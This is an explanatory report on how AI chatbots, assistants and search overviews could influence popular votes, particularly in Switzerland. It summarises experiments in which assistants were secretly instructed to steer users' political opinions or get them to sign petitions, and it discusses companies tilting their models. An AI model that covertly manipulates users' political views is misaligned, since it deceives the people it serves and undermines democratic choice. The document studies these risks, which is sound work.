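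People may also listen less patiently outside an experiment. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, expects people to discount what an AI tells them as they discount politicians and news media they distrust. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments produced some of the largest effects, accept that it would be hard to keep people in conversation for 14 minutes without paying them. They add that platforms' identity checks may stop chatbots from reaching some of the people they are meant to persuade.

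The evidence on reach supports the sceptics where campaigns have to attract people to a chatbot. Their evidence from 2024 is weaker support for a general conclusion about popular votes, because it comes largely from elections, in which many voters already had firm views. The absence of dramatic effects also does not rule out a shift of half a percentage point, which would be hard to notice but could decide a close vote on an unfamiliar question.

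### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs an AI assistant could instruct it to influence its existing users, so the company would not need to attract an audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work. The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice input and a phone app, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. Participants first used the assistant for four weeks to become familiar with it.

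The topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm opinions on it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
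| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of basic income when an opportunity arose | Impressions of autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Impressions of autumn |
| One overt conversation | 632 | Unmodified | A chatbot argued against the user's view of basic income |

Under the covert instruction, the assistant was to mention basic income at most once per conversation, with one or two sentences of argument, and only if the user was already discussing something related. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. About 81% of each group, or 2,566 people, answered the final survey.

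Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued for (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069). This result is only just statistically significant, in a test that looked only for movement in that direction. The single overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.31 to 0.41).

Velez and colleagues also treated a survey question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot measure. Covert persuasion changed the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the overt conversation changed it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9). The covert effect was much smaller, but the experiment does not rule out a true effect of 1 or 2 points, which would be enough to decide a close vote.

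### Why so few users met the subject

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income. After five weeks only a third had. People mostly used the assistant for other things, and it was not allowed to force the subject into an unrelated conversation, such as one about a holiday. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Other political subjects would have offered fewer opportunities. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

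To create more opportunities, the researchers added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. They made both changes for all three groups so that only the covert instruction differed. The share of the covert group that had encountered basic income then rose to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

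Low reach explains only part of the weak result. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the intended argument at least once. Dividing the overall effect by this increase gives an estimated effect of only 0.068 standard deviations for the people who were reached. If the assistant had reached everyone with the same brief remarks, it would still have had less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

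Brief remarks may be weak arguments. In a covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words, while the overt chatbot wrote 212. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had discussed something related to basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. These people selected themselves through their use of the assistant, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

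Users in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and did not send noticeably fewer messages during the experiment. A company might lose some goodwill by persuading users covertly, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that users would leave before a vote.

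The study could overstate or understate the effect of AI persuasion before a real vote. Payment and the added news stories created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But participants knew that they might encounter persuasive information, and the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions. They did not train it to be more persuasive or steer it towards biased sources. The subject was also not on the ballot, and before a popular vote some users raise the subject themselves.

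### The audience AI assistants already have

An earlier pilot on the same assistant comes closer to that situation. For nine days in July 2026, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with the assistant. They secretly instructed it to argue to about half of them that social media is good for mental health, and to give the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the overt conversation on basic income did. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, nine weeks after the instructions ended. The pilot was not preregistered, but it suggests that hidden persuasion works much better when the user has come to discuss the subject.

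Some voters ask AI assistants about their choices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic voting options in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides and recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, to stop the Republican candidate.

Such requests are a very small share of what people ask. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. However, the political share of conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May.

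But a small share of conversations can still involve many people. Participants in the basic-income experiment had 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks, and 1,501 of them (0.7%) concerned the coming midterm elections, including state ballot measures. If those 1,501 were spread evenly, nearly half the participants had one, but far fewer did if a few politically engaged people had most of them. The count also stops five weeks before election day, when many voters had probably not yet started to look at their ballots.

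Suppose that 20% of voters ask an AI assistant about a measure shortly before they vote, and that a slight bias in its answers changes the votes of 2 in every 100 of them. The result would move by 0.4 percentage points. A campaign chatbot that reached 1% of voters would have to change the votes of 40 in every 100 of those voters to do the same. AI overviews might reach even more voters, since people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot.

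### If one side uses the tools first

If opposing campaigns adopt the same tools, their gains could cancel out, but this may take more than one vote. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats in 2026, although the Wisconsin group supported a left-wing candidate. The company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026.

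A political party that falls behind in one election can catch up for the next, but a committee formed to oppose a single ballot measure may not get another chance. Some proposals have almost no organised opposition, in which case the no side's half of the formula would be close to zero and the yes side would keep its whole gain. That gain is still limited by reach, so a campaign that uses chatbots before its opponents do will gain little if few people answer them.

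Even if both sides had equal access to AI systems, the contest might still be unequal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the most capable systems could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### The least well-measured quantity

The immediate effect has the most evidence of the three quantities, from experiments with tens of thousands of participants, but it remains uncertain how far those effects carry over to real ballots. Persistence has been measured less often, but the results fit a plausible pattern of decay. Roughly 60% of the effect remained after three weeks in the social-media pilot. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on college tuition for illegal immigrants, support was 13 points higher immediately after the persuasion and about 5 points higher five weeks later. There is little evidence on the last few days before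 a vote, which matter most to a campaign.

Reach is the least well measured of these quantities, especially for AI assistants. Campaigns can count replies to their text messages, and advertising platforms can count views. Conversations with an assistant are private, and a survey can ask people whether they consulted one but not reliably establish what it told them. Reach is also more uncertain than the other quantities. If an assistant reaches 20% of the people voting on a measure rather than 1%, its possible influence is twenty times larger. To narrow this range, AI companies would have to count how many different users in a state or canton asked about each measure, and when.

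## What changes when votes are frequent

Frequent votes could add to the risk from AI persuasion by giving campaigns more results to try to change, and perhaps by making each result easier to change. For example, a campaign with a 2% chance of reversing any single result would have about a 15% chance of reversing at least one of the eight federal decisions that Switzerland took between June and November 2026. In a country that holds one popular vote in a decade, the chance would be only 2%, although much more might depend on that vote.

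The second possibility is harder to establish. It depends on whether AI brings more questions to the ballot, whether voters and parties have enough attention for them, and whether campaigns get better with practice.

### The argument that AI will multiply initiatives

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), the political scientist David Altman predicts that AI will make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent. He regards these votes as a safety valve because they let people act on a grievance between elections. They work that way only if voters hear competing arguments, civil society is strong and people trust the process.

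Altman argues that three hurdles used to limit the number of initiatives. A committee needed lawyers to draft a text that would survive in court, volunteers to collect signatures, and money to persuade the public. A language model can now write the draft. Software can direct volunteers to the streets where sympathisers live, and fake accounts can make the cause look popular. During the campaign, each voter receives a different message. Unions and charities cannot reply in time because they have to hold meetings and build agreement.

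Altman illustrates this with an invented European country in 2029, where an AI-driven initiative for mass deportations passes with 58% of the vote. The essay contains no new data on how many initiatives AI has helped to launch. Its real examples of rushed votes are a 2024 referendum in Qatar, held a few weeks after the emir announced it, and a 2025 consultation in Hungary on Ukraine's accession to the European Union. Governments organised both, so they are weak evidence about citizens' initiatives. The essay's claim that personalised messages are far more effective conflicts with experiments by Argyle and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, in which tailoring added little.

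One of Altman's remedies is a compulsory "cooling-off" period between the day an initiative qualifies and the vote. Swiss federal initiatives already have a similar delay because the government and parliament debate them first, often for years. AI could speed up drafting and signature collection without making the vote come much sooner.

### Persuading people to sign

Experiments now provide some evidence on signature collection. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults for two studies based on real petitions about subjects such as nuclear weapons, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for one petition and then exchanged messages with an AI model for about seven minutes. In most conversations, the model tried to persuade the participant to sign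 without revealing this aim. The control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition on a separate page by entering their name and email address, and only completed signatures counted.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). The second study used some newer models, different instructions and partly different petitions, so the difference between the two results does not measure how much AI improved in those six months.

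The chatbot gained additional signatures mainly from people who already supported the petition, but it changed opinions mainly among people who did not. The versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading people and mobilising them.

At this stage, a committee only needs to mobilise supporters. If 30% of Switzerland's 5.6 million eligible voters sympathised with an initiative, one sympathiser in 17 would have to sign for it to qualify. The table shows what the Swiss thresholds would mean for a campaign that relied on chatbots alone, if every 100 conversations produced 20 additional signatures, about the rate in the second study.

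| | Initiative | Optional referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signatures needed | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of eligible voters | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Time allowed | 18 months | 100 days |
| Average needed per day | About 180 | 500 |
| Chatbot conversations needed | 500,000 | 250,000 |

A campaign would find it hard to collect enough signatures for a Swiss initiative or referendum with a chatbot that has no existing users. In Wisconsin, about 1% of the voters who received a text message replied to the campaign's chatbot. At that rate, texting every eligible voter in Switzerland would lead to 56,000 conversations and about 11,000 additional signatures. That is about a ninth of the 100,000 signatures an initiative needs and just over a fifth of the 50,000 a referendum needs.

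Even this estimate assumes that unpaid members of the public would behave like the participants, who earned about £12 an hour and so had a reason to stay until the end. The British petitions were also easy to sign and had no legal force, while Swiss supporters have to fill in a paper form by hand.

Street collectors usually don't need a long conversation to get a signature. Bühlmann and Schaub (2023) interviewed 12 people for *Staatspolitische Auswirkungen von E-Collecting*, a study for the Federal Chancellery, and some of them said that most passers-by who stop will sign after a few words. The hard part is getting people to stop, and the experiments avoided that problem by paying participants.

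### Signing online

In Switzerland, someone persuaded by an online campaign to sign an initiative or referendum petition must still print a form, complete it by hand and post it. Electronic signature collection (e-collecting) would let that person log in with a state-approved electronic identity and sign immediately. A chatbot or advertisement could then link directly to the signing page.

The canton of St. Gallen began Switzerland's first trial of electronic signature collection on 1 September 2026 (Maron 2026, *St. Gallen startet Pilotversuch mit E-Collecting*). The trial covers cantonal initiatives and referendums whose collection periods start after that date. Voters sign on the canton's platform, which they can also reach by scanning a code at a street stall. No more than half of the signatures for a proposal may be electronic, so committees must still collect the rest on paper.

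In the summer of 2026, the federal parliament created the legal basis for e-collecting trials. According to Netzwoche's *Gesetzliche Grundlage für E-Collecting ist bereit für die Schlussabstimmung* (2024, updated through June 2026), the trials will be limited in time and possibly to certain places, and the Federal Council was expected to decide at the end of 2026 whether to begin them.

Experts disagree about what e-collecting would do. Bisaz and Serdült (2017) consider it a bigger revolution for Swiss direct democracy than electronic voting. They see risks for the political system but think solutions exist. Bühlmann and Schaub expect no strong rise in the number of initiatives and referendums, at least in the short and medium term.

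Their forecast draws on what happened when taking part became easier in other ways. Swiss cantons require very different numbers of signatures, yet these differences do not explain how many initiatives and referendums each canton has. Letting people sign petitions online did not lead to more petitions. Earlier research they cite found that postal voting raised turnout by about four percentage points, while trials of internet voting did not raise it.

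Growth would most likely be in what one interviewee called "pop-up referendums", which loose groups of angry citizens launch soon after a decision in parliament. Individuals started one in 2018 against a law on the surveillance of social insurance claimants. But despite anger and publicity, a referendum against how parliament carried out an initiative on mass immigration failed to collect enough signatures without the support of an established organisation.

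Bühlmann and Schaub wrote in January 2023, when ChatGPT was only weeks old. They expected little change from e-collecting, and one of their main reasons was that parties and established organisations worry more about the cost of the later campaign than about the cost of signatures. E-collecting doesn't reduce campaign costs, but AI could, which makes their forecast somewhat less secure. The reduction would be limited, however, because delivering messages would cost as much as before.

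Signature collection has also become stricter. After a scandal over forged signatures, the Federal Council introduced countermeasures that it now considers effective. *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»* (Bernet, 2026) also reports a claim that officials have struck out 10,000 signatures that would once have counted. Committees with money can still pay people to collect signatures, since the upper house of parliament rejected a ban in September (Kleinschmidt, 2026, *Sammeln von Unterschriften gegen Geld bleibt zulässig*).

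The main concern is the kind of proposal that might reach the ballot, since more proposals would not in themselves make any vote easier to manipulate. The Bundeskanzlei's *E-Collecting* (2026) summarises an online consultation in which participants worried about a "click democracy", where people sign one proposal after another, and about waves of emotion set off by disinformation. One comment warned that a referendum could qualify online without anyone prepared to run the campaign afterwards. Voters might then hear from only one side. These concerns come from a few participants, about ten in each discussion, and the St. Gallen trial has not yet shown whether they are justified.

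### Who campaigns when there are more votes

Parties have limited money and staff, so additional votes could leave more questions without a proper campaign. In Paulissen's data, the largest Swiss parties already did not advertise in most votes. A party that can afford four campaigns a year would miss four votes out of eight, or eight out of twelve. This is conjecture, because parties might raise more money or spend less on each campaign. But if it is right, frequent votes would lead to more one-sided campaigns, in which poorly informed voters seem easiest to influence.

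### Choice fatigue on long ballots

Voters face a similar limit called choice fatigue, the tendency to put less effort into each decision after making many others. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) uses a natural experiment to study it. Because local ballots differed in length, some voters reached a given contest after only a few decisions and others after many.

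Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to skip a contest or use a shortcut, such as choosing the first candidate on the list or voting to keep things as they were. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue, there would have been 8% fewer abstentions, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. *The effects of choice context on decision-making*, apparently an earlier version of the same research, found that moving a proposition ten places down the ballot added 1.3 percentage points to the no vote and 0.7 points to the share of voters who left it blank.

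By that estimate, the last of California's 14 propositions in November 2026 would have received a no vote about 1.7 percentage points higher than if it had come first. On a Swiss ballot with four questions, the difference would be 0.4 points. Both figures assume that each additional question has the same effect.

Not all the evidence supports choice fatigue. Statewide results from Texas and California suggest that a lower position on the ballot does not make a proposition do worse. Propositions on long ballots did receive less approval than those on short ballots, but long and short ballots may also contain different kinds of proposals.

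If fatigue does affect votes, it helps the side that wants a no vote. A campaign against an obscure measure near the end of a long ballot might need to persuade fewer people, and a campaign for it might need to persuade more. Fatigue might also lead voters to ask an AI assistant for a quick answer, though the ballot studies did not examine this.

These studies are about many decisions made in one sitting, so they do not show that people tire of voting every three months. A Swiss voter has weeks to complete a short ballot and a break before the next one. Californians vote every second November, but their ballots are long, so the studies give more reason to expect fatigue in them than in Swiss voters.

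### Voting on some questions and skipping others

Swiss citizens can also save effort by voting only when a subject matters to them, which researchers call selective participation. With an average turnout of 48.5%, different people may therefore vote each time. For example, if 25 out of 100 citizens always voted, 47 voted half the time and 28 never voted, average turnout would be 48.5%, but 72 citizens would take part in at least some votes.

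Selective participation can protect a result because some of the people who would be easiest to mislead stay at home. This protection weakens when a prominent question shares the ballot with an obscure one.

On 14 June 2026, voters decided on both an initiative to cap the population and a change to the law on civilian service. Turnout was high, at 58.9%, probably because of the population initiative. If everyone who normally votes also voted that day, more than one in six of the people who turned out would have stayed at home on an average voting Sunday. Some of these extra voters may have left the civilian service question blank, but the rest helped decide it even though they had probably come to vote on the population cap.

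A campaign might therefore gain more by influencing who turns out than by changing opinions. The petition experiments suggest that AI can move sympathisers to act, but they did not measure turnout, and signing a petition straight after a conversation is easier than remembering to vote weeks later.

### What a campaign can reuse

Organisations that run frequent campaigns already learn from each one. According to Bühlmann and Schaub, many Swiss committees keep track of which partners and methods brought in signatures. Online platforms such as WeCollect hold the email addresses of people who have agreed to hear about similar causes, so each signature drive helps build an audience for the next.

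The design of e-collecting could affect this advantage. Committees would know less than they do now if a government platform showed them only how many people had signed. Participants in the Bundeskanzlei's consultation disagreed on whether the system should record which organisation had obtained each signature. Some wanted this for transparency, while others put the secrecy of signing first.

AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a message, and a campaign can test them with surveys at any time. A real vote also lets it test them against an official result. A group could send its material to randomly chosen municipalities and compare their results with those elsewhere, as Rogers and Middleton did with precincts in Oregon. With four voting days a year, a Swiss group could do this 16 times in four years, while a Californian group that used only the November ballots could do it twice.

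Testing which messages work best may not be very useful for collecting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies in their second study, including emotional appeals, asking people to make a concrete plan, and a combination of all the others. The weakest raised signing by 16.2 percentage points and the strongest by 23.7, so most of the gain came from having the conversation at all. A campaign would need more than 6,000 people in each group to reliably distinguish a message that led 22% of people to sign from one that led 20% to sign.

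The strategies differed much more in how far they changed opinions than in how many signatures they gained, so testing could be more useful to a campaign that wants to convert opponents. The tests would have to measure changes in opinion, because giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but gained the fewest signatures.

Tactics that work in a vote on a tax law may fail in one on animal welfare. Nobody has shown that AI campaigns become more persuasive from one popular vote to the next, and their opponents would have the same opportunities to learn. Organisations that return to the same subject with the same supporters seem more likely to gain a lasting advantage, as was already true before AI.

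### Whether practice protects voters

Frequent votes might also make a country harder to manipulate. In Swissinfo's *Foreign disinformation attacks target Switzerland*, Michael Hermann, who heads the polling institute Sotomo, argues that everyone in Switzerland discusses the same subject at the same time, so if one side makes a false claim, the other can correct it. In countries that only hold elections, he argues, a falsehood can more easily spread unchallenged among part of the population. He still considers Switzerland particularly vulnerable because its citizens need accurate information to decide policy questions.

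This is a pollster's argument, though people sometimes treat it as the official Swiss view. The official whom Swissinfo quotes, Deputy State Secretary for Security Policy Pälvi Pulli, made the narrower claim before the June 2026 vote that the authorities had not noticed any disinformation campaign to disrupt a Swiss election or referendum. That could mean Switzerland was resilient, nobody had seriously tried, or an attempt had gone unnoticed.

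Hermann's argument depends on someone being there to object, but almost nobody was there to object in the 2023 campaign on the minimum tax. It also depends on false claims being public, and claims made in a private chatbot conversation are not.

Most partisans ended up siding with their party in the 2006 asylum campaign, which is some evidence that practice helps when the subject is familiar. In surveys by Petitpas and Sciarini, Swiss voters also knew their parties' recommendations better than Californians did, but Swiss parties' more active campaigning could explain this difference even if frequent voting had no effect.

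The two Swiss votes in the same surveys are a better test because they took place on the same day, so voters had the same voting experience for both. Yet far more party supporters knew their party's position on the climate law than on the minimum tax. Voting experience evidently did not make up for a quiet campaign on an unfamiliar subject. Researchers could isolate the effect of frequency by comparing similar proposals in cantons that vote more and less often.

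Voting again can also correct a mistake. Judging by the follow-up survey by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of the opinion change from a single AI conversation would probably have worn off if the same question returned a year later, unless the campaign repeated the conversation.

How soon a question can return to voters depends on the result. If voters reject an ordinary law, parliament can pass a new version. If they approve an initiative, its opponents can remove it only through another constitutional vote, which requires a double majority and would probably come several years later. Opponents may be able to limit its effects sooner, because parliament usually has to write a law to implement the initiative, and opponents can force a referendum on that law.

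## Search engines and chatbots as sources of voting information

Voters who look up a proposal usually type its name into a search engine or ask a chatbot to explain it. Google has about 90% of the Swiss search market and has shown AI overviews there since March 2025, according to slides on the Swiss Federal Chancellery's website. Most readers probably expect these overviews to be neutral.

### How an answer can tilt without anyone intending it

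The system behind an AI overview or a web-searching chatbot can favour one side when it searches for pages, when it selects some of them, and when it writes a short text based on those pages and on what the model learned in training.

During the June 2026 campaign on capping the Swiss population, the civil society organisation AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich collected more than 45,000 Google AI overviews, with about 940,000 citations. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* reports that about 78 web addresses accounted for more than half of those citations. If Google happened to favour a few pages from one side, thousands of overviews would repeat that side's points.

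The model's overview must then leave some things out. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026) explains that, besides setting a population limit, the initiative would have required Switzerland to terminate agreements that add to population growth if the population passed 10 million. These would eventually have included the agreement on free movement with the European Union. An overview that mentioned only the limit would be accurate but omit a consequence that about one in eight no voters later gave as a reason. Describing the treaties at length and barely mentioning housing would underplay the housing shortages and rising rents that 15% of supporters cited.

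The media research centre fög (2025) at the University of Zurich tested ChatGPT and Perplexity with 1,176 prompts in German and French. About one in ten answers contained an error, for example about how Switzerland would finance the 13th pension payment, the subject of the VAT vote in November 2026.

The answer voters get also depends on how they word the question. Opponents of the population cap called it the "chaos initiative", while supporters preferred "sustainability initiative", and a voter who searches for either name may get pages that use that name. DIW Berlin (2026), a German economic research institute, cites a test in which ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek responded to 38 statements from a voting-advice tool. Both the choice of model and the wording of the prompt could affect the answers.

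### Google results before the 2023 climate vote

Language can also make a difference. Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) found this in *Popular Votes and Algorithms in Switzerland*, a study of ordinary Google results before the vote on the Swiss climate law. Their software simulated 46 users, who entered 12 queries in German, French and Italian on 30 March 2023 and again on 12 June, six days before the vote. The researchers labelled each first-page result by source type and position on the law.

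| Language of the query | Results that supported the law, March | Results that supported the law, June |
|---|---|---|
| German | 38% | 26% |
| French | 34% | 35% |
| Italian | 28% | 39% |

Results that opposed the law were always a minority, even for queries suggesting that the user wanted to vote no. Only about 10% to 20% of the results for those queries focused on arguments against the law, although the figure was almost 50% for the German query in June. When a query suggested a yes vote, between 50% and 70% of the results supported the law.

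German results clearly identified the Swiss People's Party as an opponent of the law. French results did so only partly and only in June, and Italian results not at all. For voters who rely on party cues, this gap could matter more than the balance of arguments. An Italian speaker who usually votes with the party, or against it, might have read the whole first page of results without learning the party's position.

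The difference is probably due in part to which pages were available. French and Italian queries returned more pages from companies and non-governmental organisations, including some from outside Switzerland, and the organisations tended to support the law. Most Swiss parties supported it too, so an accurate sample of party websites would also have contained more support than opposition.

All the simulated users searched from the Zurich region. Google adjusts its results to the user's location, so people in Geneva or Lugano may have seen different results. The white paper also did not measure whether the results affected anyone's vote.

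### Two audits of the vote on the population cap

During the June 2026 campaign, the Zurich advertising agency Feinheit examined how chatbots and AI overviews presented the population initiative. ChatGPT and Google Gemini gave more arguments against it, whereas Google's AI overviews were "on the side of the initiative's supporters", according to Swissinfo's *How Google’s AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*. Google makes both Gemini and the overviews, so a company-wide political leaning would not easily explain the difference.

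Swissinfo does not say how many questions Feinheit asked, in which languages, or how it decided that an answer took a side. If Feinheit asked each question only once, some of the differences could be due to chance. If it counted arguments, a long list of weak objections would have counted for more than one strong point in favour. The audit justifies a closer look at these products, but it does not establish how far any of them leaned.

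AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich published far more about their method. From 13 April to 14 June, their software searched Google and Bing twice a day from Zurich and Bern. Its 456 queries, in five languages, combined various names for the initiative with endings such as "summary", "how to vote?", "pro" and "no". In the main analysis, the researchers dropped one group of names that opponents used, so that each side's vocabulary would appear about equally often. Google answered 43% of the remaining queries with an AI overview.

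Seven people read and labelled the 638 most-cited links, which accounted for about 82% of all citations. They considered around a third of the sources balanced, and more criticized the initiative than supported it.

This does not necessarily contradict Feinheit's finding about Google, because an answer can cite a page without sharing its position. An overview can use a critical newspaper article to explain what the initiative's supporters want. Hertweck told Swissinfo that the overviews usually listed arguments for both sides but sometimes explained one side at greater length. That was an initial impression, and the researchers had not yet measured how balanced the texts were.

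A fair selection of sources would probably also be mostly critical, because the initiative was opposed by the government, parliament, most large associations, and every party except the Swiss People's Party and the small Federal Democratic Union. Their websites alone would supply more critical pages than supportive ones. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two people independently labelled the same 178 links and disagreed about the topic or position of 47.

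The researchers could learn much less about Bing. The share of its results with an AI overview fell from around 80% to almost zero within days, possibly because Microsoft had detected the automated searches. Google changed its page layout several times, which caused the researchers' software to miss citations until they repaired it. Companies can therefore disrupt outside audits of their products, even unintentionally.

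It is hard to tell from voting patterns which audit was right. In gfs.bern's survey, 38% of people who informed themselves mainly online voted for the initiative, compared with 45% of those who relied mainly on print, television and radio. Age could produce this gap even if online information did not hurt the initiative, because only 33% of voters under 30 supported it and they probably use the internet more.

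### What a one-sided overview does to opinion

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an overview can change opinions. In the experiment, 2,004 American adults each saw a mock page of search results about one of four health topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

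About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw an AI overview of about 100 words that presented only the benefits or only the harms. The overview used only information from the results, so any effect came from selection and emphasis.

The table converts the paper's six-point scales to 0–100. Each figure is the movement towards the overview's position, compared with people who saw no overview.

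| | Overview of benefits | Overview of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic, such as drinking raw milk | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Intention to act, such as drinking it | 2.9 (not significant) | 6.9 |
| Support for a policy, such as restricting its sale | 1.3 (not significant) | 6.8 |

Support for a policy is the closest of these measures to a vote. Only the overview of harms clearly affected it, which would fit the idea that raising doubts persuades people more easily than promising benefits. However, the difference between the effects of the two kinds of overview was not statistically significant.

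The study found that AI overviews of benefits had a stronger effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who were less familiar with the topic, but familiarity made no significant difference to the overviews' effect on policy support. Overviews of harms did not work better on unfamiliar topics. Swissinfo's description of AI overviews as particularly persuasive for users with little knowledge of a topic is therefore broader than these results. Participants also rated their own familiarity after seeing the page, and the study did not test their knowledge.

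The results for trust in AI were more consistent. Among people who trusted it more, information about benefits had a stronger effect on attitudes and intentions, and information about harms had a stronger effect on intentions and policy support. Moving the overview from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on policy support.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of a typical overview before a popular vote. Participants did not choose the question, could not click on the links and gave their opinions immediately. Xu and colleagues also made the overviews completely one-sided, while Google's usually mention both sides. An overview that gave one side 60 words and the other 40 would presumably have a much smaller effect, though it might still matter on an unfamiliar, technical proposal.

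### A chatbot based on the official booklet

The same technology could help people who would otherwise vote without reading anything. Before the Swiss votes of 9 June 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna tested BallotBot, a GPT-based chatbot that answered questions using official texts. They planned to recruit 1,000 voters and randomly give each either the chatbot or a PDF of the official voting booklet (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2024, *BallotBot*).

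Participants used their source to answer five factual questions about the proposals and earned 0.20 francs for each correct answer. The researchers planned to compare how many answers were correct, how confident people felt and how long they took. Participants also said how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question, as a measure of how much effort the task seemed to require. At the end, they could ask the chatbot a question of their own or look up the answer in the booklet, but they were not paid for this.

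The trial's registry entry marks it as completed but contains no results, so it gives no evidence that BallotBot improved knowledge. Its summary includes the effect on expected turnout among the research questions, but the planned outcomes include neither turnout nor vote choice. A chatbot could therefore have succeeded on every listed measure while moving its users towards one side.

The design sets a demanding standard because the chatbot had to do better than a document that voters already receive. But participants had their source in front of them while they answered, so the study tested whether they could find a fact quickly for a payment of 0.20 francs, not whether they would remember it or care about it when filling in a ballot.

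Limiting a chatbot to the booklet removes one source of bias, because the booklet contains the case for each side and the model no longer has to select among websites. But the model still selects which parts to repeat. Users also get answers only to the questions they think to ask, whereas someone who leafs through the booklet will come across objections they had not considered.

### How many voters use AI to inform themselves

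The main Swiss survey on voting behaviour does not show how many people use AI to prepare for a vote. After the June 2026 vote, gfs.bern surveyed 3,305 eligible voters for the Federal Chancellery and asked about 15 sources of information, none of which was an AI assistant or an AI overview. Of those who voted, 85% had used the official booklet, 80% newspaper articles, 71% news websites and 42% social media. Someone who had read an AI overview on Google might have counted it as a news website or not mentioned it.

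Other surveys give only rough limits on how many people use chatbots for voting information. Comparis (2026), a Swiss price-comparison service, found that 76% of adults used AI chatbots, up from 50% in 2024, but this includes use for any purpose. In 2025, 8% of people in Switzerland and 18% of those under 25 used chatbots for news, according to Reuters Institute figures that fög cites. However, young people are less likely to vote. In June 2026, 49% of citizens under 30 voted, compared with 77% of those aged 70 and over.

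The number of undecided voters matters as much as the number who use AI. In the gfs.bern survey, 73% said they had known from the start how they would vote on the population cap. On the change to the civilian service law, which received less attention and passed with 52.5%, about 40% decided during the campaign or at the last moment. Even if AI answers had reached all of these voters, about one in 16 of them would have had to switch from yes to no to reverse the result. Reversing the population cap result would have required more than one in six late deciders to switch from no to yes, and the yes side would also have had to win enough cantons.

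People do not always remember when they decided, so these figures are approximate. Still, they suggest that an unintentional bias would matter more on the second question on a ballot than on the most widely discussed one.

### What an auditor would have to measure

If an AI overview gives four arguments against an initiative and two in favour, the overview may be biased, or the initiative may have more serious problems than advantages. An overview that always gave three arguments for each side would look fair, but it might have to include a weak argument for one side or leave out a good one for the other.

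To distinguish these cases, an auditor needs to compare the answer with an outside source. One candidate is the official booklet, which gives both sides equal space to make their case. An auditor could list each side's main points in the booklet and check which ones the answer includes. This would detect omissions without requiring the auditor to judge which side is right, although a campaign may have left inconvenient facts out of its own text.

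An auditor could also use press coverage as a standard and check whether an overview's sources differ from it. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss popular votes, has an analysis of how the media covered the population initiative. However, the press can also neglect one side.

Voters' own reasons provide a third comparison. In June, 54% of yes voters mentioned immigration and only 4% mentioned sustainability, though "sustainability" was in the initiative's official title. An overview based on the title's literal meaning would have misdescribed what most supporters wanted. But researchers can collect these reasons only after a vote, when the campaign and perhaps AI answers have already influenced them.

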